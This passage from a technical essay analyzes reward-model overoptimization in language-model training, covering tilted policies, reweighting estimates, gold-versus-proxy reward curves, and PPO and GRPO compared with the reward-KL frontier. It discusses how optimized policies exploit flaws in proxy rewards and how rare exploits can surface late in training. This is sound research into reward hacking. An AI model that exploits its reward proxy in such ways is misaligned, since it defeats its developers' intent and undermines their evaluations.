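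A few outputs also dominate the sums as the KL divergence from the base model grows. With Gaussian scores and 8,192 outputs, the largest weight is typically about 3% of the total at 2 nats and over 10% at 4 nats. At β = 0.1 and a score variance of 1, the highest score exceeds the next by about 0.25 on average, and a gap of that size makes the top output's weight about 12 times the next one's.

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking convergence with the average size of the largest weight, using a threshold such as 1%. They prove that a more common check, which estimates the variance from the same samples, can signal convergence far too early when Z is known, and they think the same may be true of self-normalized weights. Their own check can also fail. In their example, the target distribution gives half its probability to one outcome that the sampling distribution produces once in N draws.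 A sample much smaller than N will probably miss this outcome, and then all its weights will be equal.

The rare exploit from the section on gold curves behaves similarly. At t = 2 the tilted policy produces the exploit 23% of the time, and the divergence is 3.58 nats, so e^D is only 36. Yet a pool of 8,192 samples has a 44% chance of containing no exploit, and then the estimated gold reward never falls. If the pool contains one exploit, with a proxy score of 5, that output gets about 27% of the weight. Averaging over 128 prompts would reveal the drop in gold reward if each prompt had such exploits. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the 128 pools together would contain about one.

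### Gold reward and the amount of preference data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses reweighting to test the prediction that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold reward is the score from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model. The base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to a public chatbot-comparison site. About a third of the prompts were on coding. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher gold score always wins.

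They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in a single pass. They tested on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they computed the average gold gain at each tilt strength on a grid and took the highest value. They then fitted a + b·√log M to these peaks for ten values of M, and repeated the procedure with best-of-n for n up to 8,192. The table gives the R² of each fit, the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve accounts for.

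| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The choice between best-of-n and the tilt makes little difference here. Curves in which the peak grows faster with M fit badly. For the tilt with the 0.6B noiseless proxy, R² is 0.795 if the peak grows as √M and 0.564 if it grows in proportion to M.

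The noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless ones. With these labels and the 0.6B proxy, log M fits slightly better than √log M (0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n, and 0.949 against 0.947 for the tilt), but neither difference is statistically significant. According to the paper, the noise has to average out over more comparisons before the predicted shape emerges. With noiseless labels, the paper's tests favor √log M over log M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies, with a p-value of 0.002 for the 4B tilt.

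The data don't distinguish these two curves well, because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with an R² of about 0.998. The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the growth but not its size. The experiment is strong evidence that gold gains grow very slowly with data, but weak evidence that they grow as √log M.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so increasing the total from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from two to 1,000. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement.

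The fits use only the height of the peak, so errors in the estimated KL divergence don't affect them. For the same reason, the fits don't test the paper's advice to set the KL budget at about log(pM). The pool could also cut off some peaks. If p were 1, the upper bound at 300,000 comparisons would keep rising until 13.3 nats, but the pool ends at 9.0. If gold reward were still rising there, the recorded peak would be the reward at the edge of the pool.

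The paper checks the theorem's Gaussian assumption on four test prompts, chosen without looking at their rewards. The prompts concern scrolling in a scripting language, a modal-logic agent, motivational story topics and a railway recruitment exam. The gold scores have the longer lower tails mentioned earlier, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The story prompt's scores are the most skewed, and their excess kurtosis of 1.19 indicates that their tails are also heavier overall than a Gaussian's. By Lam's expansion, a skewness of −0.75 lowers the gain from tilting on gold itself by about an eighth at half a nat. The slow growth with M appears even though the Gaussian assumption is clearly wrong.

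### Frontiers for summarization and safety

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use reweighting to estimate the reward–KL frontier. They tilt the base policy by a reward model's score and measure the gain in the same score, so the experiment doesn't measure gold reward. For summarization, the base policy is a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on Reddit posts, and the reward model, also based on Pythia 1B, is trained on human preferences between summaries. For safety, the base policy is Zephyr-7B, and the prompts come from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses. The reward model is also based on Zephyr-7B and is trained on safety preferences. They estimate the frontiers from 10,000 outputs per prompt, with β from 0.01 to 10.

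They checked convergence by varying the size of the pool. At fixed values of β between 0.05 and 5, the estimated gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt, but it needed more at small β, where exp(r/β) amplifies the few highest scores. Pools of 10 or 100 gave frontiers that were consistently too low and ended too early. The first error follows from the soft best-of-n argument, and the second follows from the log S limit, which is 2.3 nats for 10 outputs and 4.6 for 100.

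The frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 outputs nearly overlap over most of the range, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 outputs are enough. That is reasonable at small divergences, but a pool of 1,000 gives no estimate above 6.9 nats, and at somewhat lower divergences both pools can miss the same rare outputs. The confidence intervals don't account for these missing outputs, because they come from bootstrapping, which only resamples existing results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues themselves list slow convergence at small β as a limitation.

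In their plots, best-of-n with n up to 10,000 lies on or near the estimated frontier throughout, while policies trained with reinforcement learning fall well below it. The agreement for best-of-n is partly automatic, because at the smallest β the tilt of a 10,000-output pool gives nearly all its weight to the top output, which best-of-10,000 also selects. The expected rewards are then almost equal, but the estimated divergence is close to 9.2 nats for the tilt and at most 8.2 for best-of-n, so best-of-n could even appear to beat the theoretical limit at that point.

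At moderate divergences, the best-of-n points lie close to the tilt's frontier, which suggests that the reward models' scores don't have long upper tails, at least within the range that 10,000 samples cover. If the scores were exponentially distributed, best-of-n would fall well short of the tilt.

### Where measured gold reward peaks

Khalaf and colleagues looked for overoptimization directly by applying best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson to fixed pools of samples, instead of tilting the whole pool. Best-of-Poisson closely matches the tilt on ranks, so its curves are good evidence about that tilt, but not about a tilt on raw scores.

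Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a Pythia model. A summarization reward model supplied the gold score. The proxy score equaled the gold score except at the top, where they reversed the relationship so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. The reversed part ranged from the top 5% to the top 20%. They measured how often the selected summary's gold score beat that of a random summary by at least 10%. This frequency rose and then fell under both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

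The reversal guarantees that m(s) eventually falls, so the experiment mainly confirms that ordinary amounts of sampling reach the bad region. The test is also mild, because the formula gives the highest proxy score to the summary at the threshold of the reversed region. Unlimited optimization would therefore still return a summary better than 80% to 95% of the pool, whereas a real exploit can produce a worthless one.

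In their second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25%, and repeated each run with four random seeds. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the responses, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all.

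Gold reward followed several patterns:

- In some runs it rose and then fell. This was more pronounced with label noise and more apparent when the proxy had less training data.
- In others it fell from the start, so the best policy was the base policy.
- In a few it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large sample counts. Khalaf and colleagues call this reward grokking and leave it unexplained. It appears in plots for proxies trained on 20,000 and 80,000 noisy comparisons.

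Averaging over 800 prompts can add turning points, so the late rises don't show that gold reward follows the same pattern on individual prompts. Separate curves for each prompt would help settle this.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with more training data, a proxy's errors may surface earlier, so that gold reward declines immediately. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by contrast, more data raised the peak gold reward. But the smallest proxy in that paper has more than 13 times as many parameters as those of Khalaf and colleagues, and a very small network may be unable to use extra comparisons.

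Soft best-of-n avoided most of the decline. With a well-chosen t, its gold reward rose to the highest level that best-of-n or best-of-Poisson reached, then stayed almost constant as n grew. This is because soft best-of-n with a fixed t approaches the tilted policy at that t as n grows, so its gold reward settles at G(t) and the policy does not go on to maximize the proxy reward.

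## How trained policies compare with the tilted optimum

Reweighting samples shows the effect of tilting, but developers usually train a network instead, and the trained policy isn't guaranteed to be a tilted distribution. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes during this kind of training. Their results match the tilting model in some respects and contradict it in others.

### Gold curves fitted in 2022

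Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The base policies were GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimized against the proxies using best-of-n and PPO, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one set.

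Writing d for √D, they fitted the gain in gold reward with one formula for each method:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall, but the reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. The gain from best-of-n returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, compared with e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and the formula then predicted gold reward well up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

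The formulas describe averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one sampled best-of-10 answer was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer was a tornado, which scored −0.34, and the best-of-30,000 answer was a pothole, which scored 0.55.

The coefficient b was smaller for larger proxies. Policy size had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is consistent with the tilting model, in which where the peak falls depends on the base policy only through the joint distribution of proxy and gold scores.

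### What the formulas would imply about the conditional gold mean

Suppose the trained policies were tilts and the proxy scores were standard normal under the base policy. Tilted scores then have mean √2·d and variance 1. The best-of-n formula corresponds to the quadratic m(s) discussed earlier. The formula for reinforcement learning requires, at high scores,

m(s) ≈ (s/√2)·(a − b·log(s/√2)).

Here the slope of m(s) falls by the same amount with each doubling of the proxy score. This is a much more gradual decline than in the quadratic case, where the slope falls by the same amount with each extra point.

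No m(s) gives this formula near the base policy, because the formula's slope in d is infinite there. For a small divergence D, no policy, tilted or not, can gain more than about σ_g·√(2D), so the true slope is at most √2·σ_g. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the base policy. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

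There is also a problem at 1 nat, where the gold gain equals the constant a because log 1 = 0. Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size. Under a tilt, the early gain is roughly proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold, so a proxy with 3 million parameters would have to correlate with gold about as well as one with 3 billion.

The clearest evidence that trained policies differ from the tilted optimum is that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. A tilted policy has at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n at any divergence, so these trained policies were not tilts. Training used β = 0, for which the optimum produces only top-scoring outputs, so the policies were expected to match a tilt only at the very end of training. The fitted curve therefore reflects both the shape of m(s) and the inefficiency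 of the training path, and m(s) can't be inferred from the curve alone.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, because this leaves out divergence that doesn't raise proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first has less gold reward than best-of-n at a given proxy reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. A tilt with a quadratic m(s) would peak lower than best-of-n, because its scores are more spread out and m(s) bends downward. (The best of 19 standard normal scores has a variance of about 0.28, compared with 1 under the tilt.) Reinforcement learning may peak higher because training changed which outputs occur at a given score, which a tilt can't do.

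### Varying the KL penalty

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so they compare its effect to early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

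For runs that converge, the tilting model predicts that changing β does not move the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. It only changes where on the curve a run ends, so an unmoved curve need not be evidence against the KL penalty.

For an idealized learner, the same holds throughout training. Suppose each output's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its penalized reward, r − β·log(π/π0), minus the policy's average of that quantity. This is the natural gradient, a form of gradient ascent that does not depend on how the policy is parametrized. Solving the equation shows that after time τ the policy is exactly a tilt, with strength

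(1 − exp(−β·τ))/β.

Without a KL penalty, the tilt strength equals τ and grows without bound. With a penalty, the policy passes through the same tilts but converges to a strength of 1/β. The penalty is then exactly equivalent to early stopping and changes neither the gold curve nor the proxy curve.

In the experiment, the penalty raised the proxy curve, so the runs without a penalty must have been below the reward–KL frontier. If gold reward depended only on the distribution of proxy scores, the extra proxy reward would normally have raised gold reward before its peak and lowered it afterward, but there was no measurable change in either direction. The tilting model therefore predicts the gold result but can't explain both results together.

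PPO complicates the test because it also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the base policy even at β = 0. Gao and colleagues write that they don't know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Fu and colleagues' finding that a larger β helped is compatible with this, since a larger β can stop the policy before gold reward collapses, which is useful even if the curve doesn't move.

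### PPO and GRPO against the estimated frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared trained policies with the frontier on the summarization and safety tasks from the previous section. They trained with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a critic. The table gives the largest gain in the optimized reward within the range of the estimated frontier, which extends to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

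| Method | Safety | Share of frontier | Summarization | Share of frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

These are maxima over the whole range. The plots show both algorithms well below the frontier at every divergence tested. For summarization, the main comparison leaves out the two best PPO runs because they were so noisy, and the PPO run it includes reached only 0.187.

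Best-of-n has no such gap. When the reward is log u, the logarithm of an output's rank, a gap is impossible because best-of-n is then exactly a tilt. This reward has a sharp upper limit and a long lower tail. Reward-model scores with longer lower tails, like those reported earlier, are at least closer to this case than exponential scores are.

Poor tuning could explain part of the gap for PPO. The sweep covered 13 runs of each algorithm for safety and 15 for summarization. PPO's best gain per run ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 on safety, so a better setting might exist outside the sweep. GRPO's ranged only from 1.89 to 2.12, so tuning is less likely to improve it much. The policies had only 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger models.

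The sweep also agrees with Gao and colleagues' results. In summarization runs with GRPO, eight answers per prompt and the same learning rate, the best gain was 0.225 at β = 0.0001, 0.243 at 0.01 and 0.282 at 0.07. A weaker penalty gave less reward within the same range of divergence, although at convergence it would give more. The trend is noisy, since five runs with identical listed settings at β = 0.1 ranged from 0.249 to 0.277.

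Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning. Other comparisons give a mixed picture:

- Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive movie reviews. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), reached a higher reward than PPO or direct preference optimization at the same divergence.
- *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) swept β on a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters. Its method trains toward a mixture of the base policy and the current one, and got more reward for less divergence than standard online methods on all three datasets.
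- *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty for PPO and for a method that learns the value of each token. The two had nearly the same reward at each divergence, on both summarization and dialogue.

The first two results suggest that better algorithms can recover some of the missing reward. The third is harder to interpret, since two algorithms can produce similar results either because both are close to the frontier or because both fall short of it for the same reason.

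One such reason could be that best-of-n uses the reward model to score candidate answers to every prompt, whereas a trained policy has the harder task of predicting from the prompt alone which answers will score well.

### Unfinished optimization

Since J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_t), a policy's penalized reward J falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π_t. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends the penalized reward as a metric for this reason. For two policies trained with the same β, dividing the gap in J by β gives the gap in their KL divergences from π_t. Z cancels, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

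The best PPO run on the safety task used β = 0.02. At that β, the end of the estimated frontier has a penalized gain over the base policy of 2.764 − 0.02·9.14 = 2.58, and the optimum's gain is at least that large. The run's penalized gain never exceeded 2.08 within the frontier's range of divergence. If the listed β is the one used in the objective, every checkpoint in that range was at least (2.58 − 2.08)/0.02, or about 25 nats, from the tilted optimum. The best of these checkpoints was still about 95 to 104 nats closer to the optimum than the base policy was.

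So the run was far from its optimum, but this doesn't show whether longer training would have helped. The network may have been unable to get closer.

### Networks that can't represent the tilt

If a network can represent only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_t). Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that some reweighted distributions can't be represented by any language model that generates one token at a time with limited computation. A policy with a small KL divergence from the tilted optimum can still differ from it in some ways.

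Dymetman gives a simple rule for comparing two policies when rewards are right-or-wrong. The more accurate policy scores higher on the objective if its advantage in accuracy exceeds β times its extra divergence from the base policy. In an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one policy is 93% accurate and nearly preserves the base proportions among correct answers. Another is 98% accurate but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the base policy are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher when β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064.

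The filtered model, which gives only correct answers in their base proportions, beats both policies at small β. If a network can't represent the filtered model, optimization leads to something like the second policy. This happened in the three-token example described earlier, where the last token could depend only on the one before it. At strong tilts, the optimized policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although another policy in the same class had a distance of 0.37. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight randomly generated base models.

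The training objective matters more when the policy can't represent the tilted optimum. Ji and colleagues show that, with enough samples, a generalized form of direct preference optimization minimizes KL(π_t‖π), whereas reinforcement learning and EXO minimize KL(π‖π_t). Minimizing KL(π_t‖π) penalizes missing any output that is common under the tilt, so a limited network spreads its probability widely, while minimizing KL(π‖π_t) penalizes producing outputs that are rare under the tilt, so a limited network concentrates it on fewer outputs. For one movie-review prompt, they compared estimates of the policies trained with EXO and direct preference optimization with the tilt. EXO followed the tilt closely among outputs that were likely under the base policy, while direct preference optimization gave too much weight to unlikely ones. But the estimates used only 256 samples, which can't show much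 about a strong tilt.

One property of the frontier survives any restriction on the network. Let π1 be the best available policy at penalty β1, with reward R1 and divergence D1, and let π2 be the best at a smaller penalty β2. Each is at least as good as the other at its own penalty:

R1 − β1·D1 ≥ R2 − β1·D2

R2 − β2·D2 ≥ R1 − β2·D1

If D2 is larger than D1, rearranging gives

β2 ≤ (R2 − R1)/(D2 − D1) ≤ β1.

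A developer can check for incomplete optimization by comparing two finished runs that differ only in their KL penalty coefficient. If the reward gained per extra nat of KL divergence is not between the two coefficients, at least one run has not reached the best policy its network can represent.

The formula for gold reward need not hold for a restricted network, because it assumes that outputs with the same proxy score keep their relative probabilities. In the three-token example, all correct sequences have a reward of 1, but the optimized policy favors those that repeat one token. If gold reward differed among the correct sequences, m(s) would no longer determine the policy's average gold reward.

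### Checkpoints that aren't tilts

Even a network that can represent every tilt usually takes another route. Ordinary gradient ascent on an output's logit (its log-probability before normalization) moves it at a rate of

π(y)·(r(y) − R),

where R is the current expected reward. The natural gradient lacks the factor π(y). In sampled training this factor appears because the policy has to produce an output before the algorithm can reinforce it, so rare outputs learn slowly.

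In the running example, where C is rare but scores best, integrating the gradient equation numerically from the base policy, with no penalty, and stopping at 0.24 nats gives:

| Policy at 0.24 nats | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Tilt | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.02 |

Gradient ascent first reinforces B, which is common and fairly good, and finds C later. It has achieved 76% of the tilt's gain in reward.

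Gradient ascent can yield higher or lower gold reward than the tilt. If only B is truly good, as in an earlier example, gold reward peaks at about 0.55 under gradient ascent but at 0.31 under the tilt. If only C is good, gradient ascent does worse than the tilt at this divergence. A rare exploit can therefore take longer to appear in training than the tilt predicts, so a proxy may look safer than it is if training stops early.

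Real training follows neither path exactly. PPO limits the size of each update. A network also shares its parameters across outputs, so reinforcing one answer changes the probability of similar ones.

The factor π(y) also helps explain the collapse that Dymetman saw in an unrestricted network. A tilt preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers. Under gradient ascent, an answer that is twice as likely as another gets twice the push, so the ratio grows. The KL penalty pulls the ratio back with a strength proportional to β, so when β is small, the policy can settle on a few answers long before the penalty restores the others. Starting from the solution for a moderate tilt reduced the collapse. Most answers there were already correct, so the push, which is proportional to the error rate, was weaker.
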